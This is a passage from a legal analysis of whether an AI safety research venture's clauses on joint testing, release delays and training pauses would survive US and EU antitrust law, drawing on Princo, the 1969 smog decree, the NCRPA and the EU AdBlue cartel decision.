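The smog case is weak as a precedent, because the carmakers admitted nothing and the court made no finding on any issue of fact or law. No judge decided whether the carmakers had agreed to a delay, whether such an agreement would be illegal per se, or whether their joint program could justify it. When Curtis approved the decree, he described the government's theory as "novel and unadjudicated". A plaintiff who challenges clause 3 can cite the case to show what the Department of Justice once thought illegal, but a court would not have to agree. (A European case against carmakers, over exhaust cleaning, did end in a formal decision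 in 2021.)

The carmakers' willingness to settle is not good evidence that they were guilty, either. General Motors said the lawsuit had left the companies little choice, because engineers who went on cooperating might later be accused of knowingly breaking the law. Attorney General John Mitchell said the government settled because a trial might take ten years and would delay the Justice Department's efforts to get the companies moving.

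The settlement did not prevent others from suing the carmakers. States, cities and individuals filed 17 lawsuits for damages, the first within a week of the proposed decree's publication. Under the antitrust statutes, the plaintiffs could not use the consent decree as proof of a violation, so they had to prove the conspiracy themselves.

### Two ways to find a place on a blank disc

Philips and Sony worked together in the 1980s on recordable compact discs. A blank disc has no music or data that a recorder can use to locate its laser, so the disc has to carry position marks. Philips proposed an analog method that encoded the position information by varying the frequency of the disc's groove, and Sony proposed a digital method. Engineers from both companies compared the two and chose Philips's because it was simple and worked well. It became part of the Orange Book, the technical standard for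 recordable discs, but Sony still patented its digital method.

Philips, Sony and a few other companies put their patents into a pool, and Philips licensed them as a package. A disc maker could use the patents only for discs that followed the standard. The royalties were between half and two-thirds of the manufacturers' selling price. Sony received 36% of the royalties on rewritable discs, although a Philips employee testified that Sony's staff had been more observers than developers of that format.

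Princo, a disc maker, took a license in the late 1990s and soon stopped paying. Philips asked the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports, to keep Princo's discs out of the United States. Princo replied that Philips and Sony had agreed to keep the digital method off the market by not letting Sony license it for any disc outside the standard. Princo argued that this was patent misuse, a defense that stops an owner from enforcing a patent it has abused.

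In *Princo Corporation v. ITC* (2010), all ten participating Federal Circuit judges assumed that this agreement existed, because the Commission had never decided whether it did. The court ruled against Princo by eight votes to two.

### Why Princo lost

Judge William Bryson gave two reasons. One, which six judges supported, concerned only patent law. An owner misuses a patent by attaching improper conditions to that patent, such as requiring a customer to buy unpatented salt for a patented salting machine. The alleged agreement restricted Sony's patent, while Philips was enforcing its own patents. Even if the agreement violated antitrust law, Princo could not use that violation to avoid paying for Philips's inventions.

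The other reason, which all eight accepted, was that Princo had not shown any harm to competition. Bryson wrote that courts judge research ventures and their ancillary restraints under the rule of reason. A promise not to compete against the venture is normally ancillary, because it assures each partner that the other will not exploit its investment. Bryson thought this especially true of partners who are setting a standard. They must choose "which technologies to promote and which to suppress", and the standard will succeed only if they all support the choice. He would have considered a quick look only if the venture were a sham, or if the restraint were not reasonably necessary to its benefits.

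Princo therefore had to show a "reasonable probability" that the digital method would have become a real competitor if Sony had been free to license it. But the Commission had found the method unreliable, and an expert for Philips had testified that its signals were very difficult to decode. Princo could not name any disc maker that had asked to use the method outside the standard. Bryson concluded that even if Philips and Sony did suppress the method, this did not harm competition.

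In dissent, Judge Timothy Dyk thought Princo had already proved enough. He considered an agreement to withhold a competing technology so suspicious that Philips should have had to justify it, and Philips's lawyer had conceded that he could think of no competitive justification. Dyk also noted that the apparent agreement to withhold the digital method dated from 1993, six years after the engineers rejected that method in 1987, so the partners could hardly have needed the agreement to choose a standard. He added that it kept everyone else from using Sony's method, as well as keeping Sony from competing with the venture. Bryson answered that this made no difference, since Sony would profit at the venture's expense either way.

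Dyk's strongest objection was to the requirement that a suppressed technology be viable. Nobody can reliably predict which inventions will succeed. In 1878 a committee of the British Parliament dismissed Edison's light bulb as unworthy of the attention of practical people. Even a mediocre technology can provide some competition. The Commission had only called the digital method's commercial prospects "doubtful", and a 1986 Sony memorandum described possible solutions to some of its problems. The Federal Trade Commission had also told the court that Princo should not have to prove the method would have worked.

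Dyk seems right that Bryson's test rewards partners who act early. If they suppress an invention before anyone can improve it, they can later point to its faults. But the majority's view is the law in the Federal Circuit, though its status is less certain elsewhere because that court mainly hears patent appeals and other appeals courts do not have to follow its views on antitrust.

### What the carmakers and the disc companies held back

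In both cases the partners' research was real, but the alleged restraints were quite different. Philips and Sony had a joint product to protect, the standard and the patents they licensed with it, and Sony's digital method might have competed with that product. The carmakers did joint research but had no joint product, and the alleged agreement took away each company's decision about when to put a device on its own vehicles.

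The partners in the two cases also stood to gain in different ways. A carmaker that waited a year saved the cost of the device, and if they all waited, none would look worse to regulators than the others. Everyone who breathed the air lost, whether or not they owned a car. In Princo, Philips protected its royalties and Sony received a share of them. If the digital method had worked, holding it back would have denied disc makers and their customers a cheaper alternative.

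An agreement was never proved in either case. The carmakers settled before trial, and the Federal Circuit only assumed there was an agreement before excusing it. There was much less doubt that the carmakers' device worked, because they were already selling cars with crankcase controls in California, whereas Sony's method had never reached the market.

### Clause 3 as the choice of a standard

Suppose the venture tests a member's unfinished model and finds that it helps users break into computer networks. The venture traces the fault to a new training method that a second member also uses. Clause 3 then requires both members to stop developing the affected models.

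The members' best argument is that, like the disc engineers, they compared technical approaches, found that one was faulty and agreed not to build on it. Their common safety rating is a kind of standard, and customers would trust it less if members kept developing models by a method that had failed. The clause is also milder than Sony's alleged promise, because it ends when the members fix the fault and lets them work on models without the fault in the meantime.

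They could add that clause 3 gives each member the kind of assurance Bryson described. A developer might be reluctant to submit an unfinished model if a bad result would stop its work while a rival whose model had the same fault carried on. Under clause 3, the developer knows the rival will have to stop too, so it has less reason to hide a problem.

The members also lack the carmakers' obvious motive for delay. All the carmakers saved money by waiting, whereas two developers that stop work lose ground to the other two members and to outsiders. But the members that carry on gain from their rivals' pause, and they partly control the body that decides which models are similar. That decision, like the timetable for tests under clause 2, would be better left to independent staff.

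### Clause 3 as an agreement not to compete in development

A plaintiff would answer that the four developers have no joint model to protect, because each trains and sells its own, as each carmaker sold its own cars. A standard can specify which models pass without requiring a developer to stop work on one that fails. Clause 3 goes further by controlling when competitors may develop their own products, which closely resembles the restraint on "individual decisions" that the smog decree prohibited.

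The argument about assurance is also weaker than it looks, because a rival that keeps developing its own model with its own staff and computers is competing. Under *PolyGram*, the members may not suppress that competition to make the venture more attractive.

A more basic problem with the comparison to *Princo* is that engineers rejected Sony's method because it worked badly, whereas a model usually fails a test for dangerous capabilities because it can do too much. A model that is good at breaking into networks is probably also good at ordinary programming, which customers would pay for. A plaintiff could therefore show a reasonable probability that the model would have become a strong competitor, and Bryson's main reason for excusing Philips and Sony would not apply. The members would have a stronger defense if the fault also made the model worse for customers, for example by causing it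 to delete their files. Stopping work on such a model would do buyers little harm, at least until someone fixed it.

The members would no doubt object that clause 3 holds back a dangerous technology, whereas the carmakers allegedly held back a safety device. This is the most important moral difference between the two cases, but it helps the members less legally, because the engineers' case rules out public safety as a defense. Clause 3 might also hold back safety work, depending on how the members read it.

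The clause requires members to stop "until they have fixed the fault", which could mean that each waits for its own fix or that all wait for the slowest. Suppose one of two members needs three weeks to fix its model and the other needs eight. If each may resume when its own model is fixed, they lose 11 developer-weeks between them. If both must wait until both models are fixed, they lose 16, and the faster member gains nothing by finishing early. Like the carmakers' common installation date, that rule would stop the companies from competing to solve a safety problem. The members should make clear that each may resume as soon as its own model passes a new test.

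The members could share the repair itself with less risk. The 1969 decree would not have let the carmakers exchange confidential work of this kind, but the 1982 version did, and *Princo* treats joint research as usually good for competition. The members would only have to avoid promising each other to wait for the repair.

Even as drafted, clause 3 would probably escape the per se rule, because it belongs to a real research venture and applies only after a failed test. But a plaintiff has the stronger argument about the second member, which must stop work merely because its untested model resembles the one that failed. That is a substantial restraint to base on a resemblance, since the members hold 80% of the market. The members could narrow the clause so that the venture tests every similar model within, say, two weeks, and work stops only on those that show the same fault. The second member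 would then lose no time if its model passed. If the model failed, the members could at least justify the pause by a fault in that model, though they would still have to explain why the developer could not decide for itself whether to stop.

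## The National Cooperative Research and Production Act: what a registered research venture may agree

In 1984, two years after the court relaxed the carmakers' decree, Congress passed a law to protect joint research from the harshest antitrust rules. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004, and it is now called the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. Under the Act, courts may not condemn a qualifying research venture per se, and a venture that registers with the federal agencies does not have to pay treble damages. But the Act excludes most agreements about what the partners do outside the venture. It would protect the example venture's testing and most of clause 1, but not clauses 2, 3 and 4.

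### What a research venture gains

The Act defines a joint venture by its purpose. The parties qualify if they work together on "theoretical analysis, experimentation, or systematic study of phenomena or observable facts", on basic engineering techniques, on prototypes, on the exchange of research information, or on making a product.

The example venture probably fits this definition. One provision covers product testing only when the venture itself makes the products, and this venture tests its members' products. But testing whether an unfinished model can help someone build a weapon is a kind of experimentation, so the broader wording should cover it. Felstead also expects joint test protocols and shared technical benchmarks to qualify.

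Under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, courts must judge the making and performance of a contract for such a venture by its reasonableness. Members get this guarantee without registering, but they need a contract. Felstead points out that informal cooperation between laboratories might therefore not be covered. For a real research venture, the guarantee adds little in federal court, because judges would probably apply the rule of reason anyway, as *Princo* shows.

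The limit on damages is worth more. If the members register, a successful plaintiff recovers its actual loss, interest and legal costs, but not three times the loss. The limit also applies to claims by states and claims under state law. A winning defendant can recover its own legal costs if the claim was frivolous or the plaintiff acted in bad faith.

To register, a member sends both agencies the members' names and a description of the venture's nature and objectives within 90 days of signing the agreement. The agencies then have 30 days to publish a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The limit on damages starts when they publish the notice, or after the 30 days if they have not, and does not apply to lawsuits already filed. If the four developers signed on March 1 and waited until May 30 to register, a customer who sued in early June might still claim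 treble damages.

Registration does not mean that the agencies have approved the venture. The Act does not require them to decide whether it is lawful, and the members cannot use the agencies' handling of the notice as evidence that it is.

### What the Act excludes

Congress excluded eight kinds of conduct from the definition of a joint venture:

1. Exchanging information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the venture reasonably requires it.
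2. Restricting how a member markets, distributes or provides any product or service. There are exceptions for sharing the venture's own products among the members and for licensing intellectual property that the venture developed.
3. Restricting the sale or sharing of inventions made outside the venture, or a member's participation in other research and development, unless this is reasonably required to prevent the misappropriation of confidential information or of the venture's results.
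4. Dividing a market with a competitor.
5. Exchanging information about production outside the venture, unless the venture reasonably requires it.
6. Restricting production outside the venture.
7. Using existing facilities for the venture's production, unless it involves a new product or technology.
8. Restricting a member's other activities in ways that the venture does not reasonably require.

Conduct on this list falls outside the Act, but it is not necessarily illegal. A court applies ordinary antitrust law to it, including the ancillary restraints test from *Polk Bros.* and *Rothery*, and a plaintiff who wins can recover treble damages. The venture's other activities keep their protection. The members cannot protect an excluded limit by describing it in their notice, because the notice covers only a joint venture as the Act defines it.

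A limit on other research can be ancillary and still fall outside the Act, because the Act's exception for such limits is much narrower than the ancillary restraints test. Under *Polk Bros.* and *Rothery*, members can defend a limit by showing that it makes their venture work better, but the Act requires them to show that it prevents someone from misusing confidential information or the venture's results. The last item on the list is worded more generously, but members cannot rely on it because it expressly leaves limits on research, marketing and production to separate rules.

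### Clause 1: confidential findings

Clause 1 restricts the members' other research, but mainly to stop them from copying one another's secrets, a purpose the exception covers. To that extent, the Act still protects the clause.

The parts of clause 1 that go too far under *Rothery* are also a problem here, since a developer that corrects its own model has not misappropriated anything. It is less clear whether a member misappropriates joint research by using it for capabilities work. The members could argue that anyone who breaks the venture's rules about its results is misusing them, but that argument would let them exempt almost any limit by writing it into those rules. They would be safer restricting the clause to other members' secrets and the venture's secret test questions.

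### Clause 2: no release during testing

Clause 2 loses the Act's protection because it restricts when a member may provide its own product to customers. The exclusion for marketing and distribution has no exception for restrictions the venture needs, so proving that testing works only before release would not bring the clause under the Act. Clause 2 has a fair chance of passing the ordinary ancillary restraints test, but the members would have to defend it without the Act's protection.

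Clause 2's exposure to triple damages matters more than clause 1's protection from them, because clause 2 would probably do customers more harm. Suppose customers prove that they lost $10 million because of clause 1 and $100 million because of clause 2. A registered venture would owe them $10 million for clause 1 and $300 million for clause 2, a total of $310 million, while an unregistered venture would owe $330 million.

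The members might do better with a safety mark that the venture owns and licenses only for models it has tested before release. A developer could still release an untested model without the mark. Since the Act allows a venture to license intellectual property it has developed, this arrangement has a reasonable claim to protection. However, no court appears to have ruled on such a mark for AI, and a plaintiff could argue that the members were using the license to control one another's releases.

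The members would also have to be careful with release dates. The venture needs the dates to schedule its tests, but the other members do not need them. If the staff passed the dates on to them, that exchange would probably fall outside the Act too.

### Clause 3: stopping work after a failed test

Clause 3 restricts a member's other research by stopping it from developing its own model. The members would need to show that this restriction protects confidential information. It usually would not, whether the model failed a test or only resembles one that did.

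The members could argue that a model becomes part of the venture's research once the venture has tested it, so stopping work on it does not restrict *other* research. That may be true of the copy in the venture's laboratory, which the staff can stop working on whenever they like. The argument is much less convincing for the original, which the developer is training at its own expense to sell.

An order to stop work might qualify in the rare case where a member had built another member's stolen training method into its model, because the order could prevent misappropriation. But the reason for stopping would then be the theft rather than the failed test.

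### Clause 4: the 12-month limit on training runs

Clause 4 has the weakest claim to protection, whether training a model counts as research and development or as production. If training is research and development, the clause restricts the members' other research without protecting any secret. If it is production, the clause restricts production outside the venture, and the Act has no exception for that.

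Felstead concludes that a pause may fall outside the Act because Congress excluded output restrictions. His conclusion is right, but the statute has no exclusion by that name. The exclusions he quotes concern commercial information, marketing and the division of markets, and they fit a delay in release better than a limit on training. The exclusions for limits on other research and on outside production support his conclusion more directly.

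A pause needs some way to detect cheating, so the members would also have to tell one another, or the venture, how large their training runs are. Because this is information about production outside the venture, the Act protects the exchange only if the venture reasonably requires it. A laboratory can test a model without knowing the size of everyone else's training runs.

The Act would be more useful to a venture that trained a model of its own, because Congress excluded from its protection limits on production other than the venture's. The venture's board could decide to train that model slowly and still be guaranteed rule-of-reason treatment. To limit damages as well, the venture would need its main production facilities in the United States. This is close to the result in *Dagher*, and neither the Act nor that decision protects limits on the members' own models.

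### Standards bodies

The 2004 amendments give similar protection to organizations that write voluntary technical standards. The protected work includes checking whether a product meets a standard, so a body that wrote a safety test for AI models and then applied it might qualify. The list of excluded conduct is also shorter, covering exchanging commercial information, dividing markets and fixing prices, but not limiting research or production.

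There are two obstacles to using this as a way around the problem with clauses 3 and 4. First, to qualify, an organization must be open, balance the interests involved, offer due process and appeals, and work by consensus. A body that four developers own and control does not meet those conditions. Second, the Act protects such an organization's work on *voluntary* standards. The organization may publish a standard for safe training, but a binding promise among four competitors to stop training is a separate agreement.

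The protection also covers only the organization, not the companies that take part in it. If the organization's work violates antitrust law, a company whose employees helped directly and which stood to benefit can still owe treble damages. Felstead leaves open whether the outside auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme could count as a standards body. Even if it could, the developers that signed contracts with it would remain exposed to treble damages.

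### The withdrawn guidelines

The two federal agencies' 2000 guidelines were less strict than the Act about what partners may agree. The agencies promised to apply the rule of reason to any limit that was reasonably related to a productive joint project and reasonably necessary to achieve its benefits, even one they would otherwise have treated as illegal per se. This test was close to the one in *Polk Bros.* and *Rothery*, and it could have covered clause 2.

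The guidelines also contained "safety zones", within which the agencies would presume a venture lawful. One covered partners with no more than 20% of the market, and another covered research ventures that faced at least three similar independent research efforts. Felstead doubts that either would have helped frontier developers. The example venture's members have 80% of the market, so they could have used only the research zone, and only if outsiders were doing comparable safety work.

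When the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, they said the document did not address new technologies such as AI. They offered no replacement and told companies to consult the statutes and cases. Andrew Ferguson, who opposed the withdrawal as a commissioner and now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has since said the decision was made "entirely out of spite and resentment". The commission quoted him when it and the Department of Justice opened the inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. The agencies asked about joint licensing, pricing algorithms, data sharing and agreements about workers, among other things, but did not mention AI safety.

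They do not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. On July 1 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them as still revisiting the guidelines, and the experts the Chamber consulted in November were still discussing what guidance should cover. Ferguson may also be reluctant to help with a pause. In September he questioned the sincerity of AI companies that want both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

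### What the commenters proposed

The comments on the inquiry divide mainly over safe harbors, which are categories of cooperation that the agencies would promise not to challenge. Alden Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, makes the most detailed case for them in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. Abbott works at the Mercatus Center, which favors free markets, and worries most that companies will abandon useful projects for fear of a lawsuit. He would protect AI research ventures and joint safety testing if any limits on the partners are reasonably necessary and the partners stay free to compete in selling their products. He would not protect bare agreements on output or limits unrelated to the venture's aims.

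Clause 1 would probably meet Abbott's conditions, while clause 4 would not. Clause 2 is uncertain, because it may be necessary for the tests but also delays the members' sales. So even Abbott, who strongly favors cooperation on AI safety, has not proposed protecting a general limit on training.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants its safe harbor partly because it hopes voluntary cooperation will make heavy regulation unnecessary. It asks the agencies to update a 2014 policy statement, still in force, on sharing information about cyberattacks. That statement deals with technical details such as attackers' internet addresses, but it does not clearly cover newer problems such as jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards.

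The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) proposes restoring the 20% threshold and adding a 25% threshold for research ventures, as in the European Union. This would do little for a pause. If the four members had the market shares used earlier to illustrate a merger, even the two smallest would together hold 35%. Four companies outside the venture with 5% each could work together under either threshold, but they are not the companies whose training most needs to be slowed.

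The investment firm a16z (2026), which backs startups, would protect joint benchmarks and evaluations but remain highly suspicious of companies that exchange plans for future output and innovation. This position suits its business, because startups can use shared tests but may suffer if the largest developers coordinate their plans. Such suspicion would also make any pause difficult, since the parties can hardly agree to slow down without discussing their plans.

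The American Antitrust Institute opposes all safe harbors because it expects powerful companies to arrange their affairs to fit inside them. It also doubts that antitrust law deters many useful projects, since customers and suppliers who benefit from a project have no reason to sue. The Institute would apply at most quick-look review to an ancillary limit that would be illegal per se on its own. The members of the example venture would then have to justify clause 4 before a plaintiff had to prove market power or harm.

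The Institute would also count only benefits in the market where the harm occurs, which rules out benefits to the general public. But it accepts that the agencies may choose not to sue when a case would plainly do more harm than good. The federal government could therefore choose not to challenge a pause if officials thought it was worthwhile.

State attorneys general could still sue. In their comment, they rejected fixed safe harbors for information exchange and asked for a broader review of each arrangement, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. A federal safe harbor for safety research might therefore reassure the developers less than its supporters hope.

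### Asking the agencies first

Companies can also ask about a particular plan before they carry it out. The Department of Justice answers with a business review letter, and the Federal Trade Commission with an advisory opinion. The department may say that it does not presently intend to sue, that it declines to state its intentions, or that it will sue. Even if it does not presently intend to sue, it may change its mind later, and the letter does not bind states or private plaintiffs.

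A favorable letter can still be useful. In 2020 the department reviewed Avanci's 5G platform, which licenses many companies' wireless patents together, and found it unlikely to harm competition. ICLE notes that the department gave weight to patent owners' ability to license their patents separately. The example venture could make a similar argument about testing, because its members would still run their own tests and sell their own models.

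In 2025 Felstead wrote that no frontier laboratory seemed to have asked for a letter about safety cooperation, and no request appears to have become public since. He suggests that the laboratories may fear the second answer, which would leave them no wiser and might prompt an investigation. The department could reduce that fear by inviting them to apply.

Both procedures often take months, which Just Security considers too slow when researchers at different companies find an urgent problem. It also considers registration under the 1984 law a poor fit because such work rarely has a formal contract. The writers helped develop the July 2026 bill on coordinated delays, so they have an interest in showing that existing procedures are inadequate. Their objections are sound for emergencies but weaker for the example venture, which has a written contract and could submit its rules before it opens.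 The department could review the procedure in clause 3 once, so the members would not need a new letter after every failed test.

### Felstead's amendment and the existing routes

Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to cover some pauses. Developers could agree to limit output if the limit was demonstrably linked to reducing a risk and came from a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. The amendment would apply only in response to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability.

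Clause 3 comes closest to this, because a failed test triggers it. The members would have to add a deadline and some form of outside review, because the clause now lasts until they fix the fault. Clause 4 has a deadline but no trigger, so it would still fail. Congress would also have to change several parts of the Act, because the limits on marketing, research and production are separate exclusions.

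The amendment would reduce what the members owed if they lost an antitrust suit, but it would do little to help them win unless Congress also told courts to count safety as a benefit. A pause that came within the Act would escape the per se rule and, if the members registered it, treble damages. The court would still apply the rule of reason, however, and under the engineers' case the members could not defend the pause on grounds of public safety.

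Felstead also wants new guidelines to explain when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. These would help a company's lawyers predict federal enforcement, but not private lawsuits.

Others think the law already allows enough cooperation on safety. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can do more joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought a standards organization might be able to deal with safety under current law. Another considered a business review letter well suited to the problem but wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

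They are probably right about most of what the example venture does. Its members could register the testing and research, narrow clause 1, and ask the department for a letter about clause 2 and a narrower clause 3. If they also asked about clause 4, the department might well answer that it would sue.

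## The EU car emissions case (2021): objective necessity in European law

The developers would also have to comply with European law, which applies to agreements that companies carry out in the European Union, wherever they sign them. In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces that law, fined German carmakers €875 million for agreeing to hold back a technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The American smog case had ended without a finding, but this one ended with a formal decision that the carmakers had broken the law. European courts also apply a much stricter test for ancillary restraints than American courts do, requiring that the joint project be impossible without the restraint. A restraint that fails this test can still qualify for an exemption, and the parties may support their claim to one with some benefits that American courts ignore.

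### Article 101

The first paragraph of Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect", and the third paragraph provides an exemption. The prohibited agreements include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A pause on training would limit technical development and probably investment.

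A restriction by object is so likely to do harm that a court can presume the harm without studying the market in detail, according to Solicitors Journal's *Anti-competitive operations*. Price fixing is the usual example. For other agreements, the authority or the plaintiff must prove actual or likely effects. Good motives seldom help the parties at this stage. In 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a plan by Irish beef processors to cut their capacity by 25% because the industry had too many plants. The Court held that the plan was a restriction by object and that the processors could raise the industry's crisis only under the third paragraph.

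The third paragraph exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Its restrictions are indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. It does not allow the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The companies must prove all four conditions. Even a restriction by object can qualify in principle, so the European rule is formally less strict than the American per se rule.

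### The size of a tank

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust cuts these emissions by 90%, according to the Italian law firm Portolano Cavallo. The car carries its AdBlue in a separate tank. For example, a 16-liter tank lasts 16,000 km if the car uses a liter every 1,000 km. If the maker doubles the dose to clean the exhaust more thoroughly, the driver must refill after 8,000 km or the car needs a tank twice as large. A carmaker that knows its rivals' tank sizes therefore has a good idea of how much cleaning they can offer.

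Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about this system. Between June 2009 and October 2014 they agreed on tank sizes, refill ranges and a common estimate of average consumption, and exchanged sensitive information on these points. According to CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, a reprint of the Commission's announcement, all the companies had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required, and the agreement assured each that the others would not compete by doing so. The Commission did not decide whether the cars met the legal emission standards.

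The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction by object. It had never before based a cartel decision only on limits to technical development. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said the case was "about how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong", as Wolters Kluwer's legal blog reports. The Commission accepted that smaller tanks make a car lighter and reduce its fuel consumption, but did not think this justified agreeing on their size. The law firm Schoenherr suspects that the Commission did not really blame the companies for installing small tanks. That seems right, since each company could lawfully have chosen a small tank on its own.

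Daimler had reported the cartel and received full immunity, which saved it about €727 million. Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million, according to Daily Sabah. Both got 10% off for settling, and Volkswagen got a further reduction for supplying evidence. The Commission also cut every fine by 20% because the type of case was new, but later offenders are unlikely to get that discount. The law firm Reed Smith (2021) called the decision a warning to competitors who cooperate on technology. A fine can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, so any member of a secret pause would have a strong reason to be the first to report it.

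Because the carmakers settled, no court reviewed the Commission's reasoning. But customers who sue for damages in national courts can use the decision as binding proof of the infringement.

How closely a pause resembles this case depends on what the developers hold back. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that Amodei wants outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver, and that Europe had already put much of this into law in August 2025. If developers agreed not to test their models more thoroughly than European law requires, they would be doing almost exactly what the carmakers did. Clause 4, the 12-month limit on the size of training runs, has the opposite aim, which is to reduce a danger. But it limits technical development much more directly than the carmakers' agreement on tanks, and the members could rely on its aim only when they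 asked for an exemption.

### What the carmakers could do together

On the day of the decision, the head of the Commission's competition department wrote to the companies about eight other forms of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), gives reasons for each. Five of them have counterparts in the example venture:

| The carmakers' cooperation | Why the department did not object | Counterpart in the venture |
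|---|---|---|
| Developing software that controls the dose of AdBlue | Each company adapted it to its own cars | Shared testing software |
| Concentrating joint work on liquid AdBlue systems | Each company could still develop and sell other systems | A joint choice of research topics |
| Setting minimum quality requirements for parts | Each company could demand more | A minimum testing standard |
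| Planning a supply network for AdBlue | Companies shared data on expected demand only in anonymous, combined form | Reports on faults that do not identify the developer |
| Preparing a common position on future laws | The companies discussed only how to influence legislation | A joint proposal for a pause required by law |

The letter gives the department's views and is not a formal decision. It also concerns cooperation among three carmakers, not companies with 80% of a market. Still, it suggests that the venture's testing and research would cause little legal difficulty as long as each member could go further than the others or try a different approach.

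### From "difficult" to "impossible"

Like Taft's rule, European law on ancillary restraints has roots in the sale of businesses. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 December 1983* (1983) concerned two subsidiaries that the Dutch company Nutricia had sold. One was Remia, a sauce maker, and Nutricia had promised Remia's buyer not to compete in sauces for ten years. In *Remia* (1985) the Court of Justice accepted that such a promise can be necessary, because a seller who knows the customers could win them back at once and put the buyer out of business. But it agreed with the Commission that four years was enough.

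A lower EU court applied the same reasoning to a joint venture in *Métropole Télévision* (2001, available on BAILII). A group of French companies had founded TPS, a satellite television service, to compete with Canal+, and gave it exclusive satellite rights to four popular channels for ten years. TPS had few rights to films and sport, and its owners said that it could not enter the market without the channels. The court answered that two other pay-television companies operated without them. It said that whether TPS needed exclusivity to succeed against Canal+ was a question for the third paragraph. It also found ten years too long, since TPS ought to have established itself sooner. Finally, the court denied that European law has a rule of reason under which judges weigh harm against benefit in applying the prohibition.

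The judges had nevertheless written that a limit could count as necessary if the project would be "difficult or even impossible" without it. MasterCard relied on this phrase to defend the fee that a shop's bank pays to the cardholder's bank on each purchase. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the "difficult" part of the test in *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014). A limit is ancillary only if the main operation would be impossible without it, not merely harder or less profitable. The limit must also be proportionate, so the Commission may point to realistic alternatives that restrict competition less.

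MasterCard argued that without a default fee, a cardholder's bank could demand any price after a purchase, because shops had to accept every card. The Commission answered that MasterCard could forbid banks from doing this. MasterCard objected that it would never have adopted such a rule voluntarily, but the Court thought it was enough that the alternative was realistic and that the card system could survive with it. The members of the example venture therefore could not defend a limit by saying that they would have refused a milder one.

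In England, MasterCard also argued that if it had to cut its fees while Visa did not, banks would move to Visa and its own network would collapse. One trial judge accepted this "death spiral" argument, but the Court of Appeal rejected it in *Sainsburys v MasterCard; AAM v MasterCard; Sainsbury's v Visa* (2018). Applying EU law, the judges asked whether a card network of this type could operate without the fee, not whether MasterCard could withstand competition from Visa. An AI developer who says it cannot slow down alone because its rivals would take its customers is making a similar argument.

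Booking.com lost on the same test. Its contracts forbade hotels to offer rooms on their own websites for less than on Booking.com, and earlier versions covered every other sales channel too. Booking.com said hotels were free riding when travelers found them on its site and then booked directly at a lower price. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 19 September 2024* (2024) held that free riding is relevant only to an exemption, even if a clause that prevents it is indispensable to the platform's commercial success. The court noted that several countries had banned such clauses and that Booking.com could still provide its service.

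In the American cases, limits survived mainly because they prevented free riding. Atlas's policy in *Rothery* made its van line more efficient, but the van line had operated without it, so a European court would probably not regard the policy as ancillary. The Sixth Circuit asks only whether a limit is "plausibly related" to a venture's purpose, a much looser test than whether the venture would be impossible without the limit.

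Passing the European test gives more protection, however. A necessary and proportionate limit on a lawful project falls outside the prohibition altogether, whereas an American court would still examine it under the rule of reason. A limit that fails the European test may still be lawful, depending on the facts, as the law firm Covington (2024) points out about price clauses like Booking.com's.

Clause 1, the ban on using confidential findings to build capabilities, is the most likely to count as ancillary. In *Booking.com*, the Court recalled that it had accepted franchise terms that kept a franchisor's know-how from helping competitors. Clause 1 likewise keeps the secrets that members reveal during testing from helping their competitors, though its wider parts would face the same problem as under American law.

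### The public-interest route after Superleague

In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice allowed the Dutch bar to forbid lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The ban restricted competition, but the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect their clients' secrets. The ruling looks promising for AI developers because the Court accepted a reason unrelated to competition, which the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to do for the engineers.

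In *European Superleague* (2023), the Court made clear that this route is narrow. FIFA and UEFA, football's governing bodies, required new club competitions to get their approval and had threatened to ban clubs and players who joined a planned Super League. The Court held that *Wouters* cannot justify a restriction by object, whatever its aim. To justify a restriction by effect, the parties must show that it pursues a legitimate public interest, is genuinely necessary for that purpose, and does not go further than necessary or eliminate all competition.

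Clause 4 would probably count as a restriction by object, because it is a direct agreement among competitors to limit technical development. If so, the members could not use *Wouters* to defend it. They might be able to use it for clause 2, which delays a release only during a test, if a court treated that clause as a restriction by effect. But the doctrine has mainly helped bodies that regulate a profession or a sport, and a company owned by four developers is not obviously such a body.

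Public control would help more. In *MasterCard* the Court noted that a sector regulator's decisions may fall outside Article 101 if most of its members represent public authorities and it must follow public-interest criteria. The developers could give such a body the power to order a pause. Giving up their own votes would not be enough. After MasterCard sold shares to the public, the banks no longer took part in setting the fee, but the Court still treated the fee as their collective decision because they kept important powers over the network and MasterCard shared their interest in the fee.

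### Benefits to customers and to everyone else

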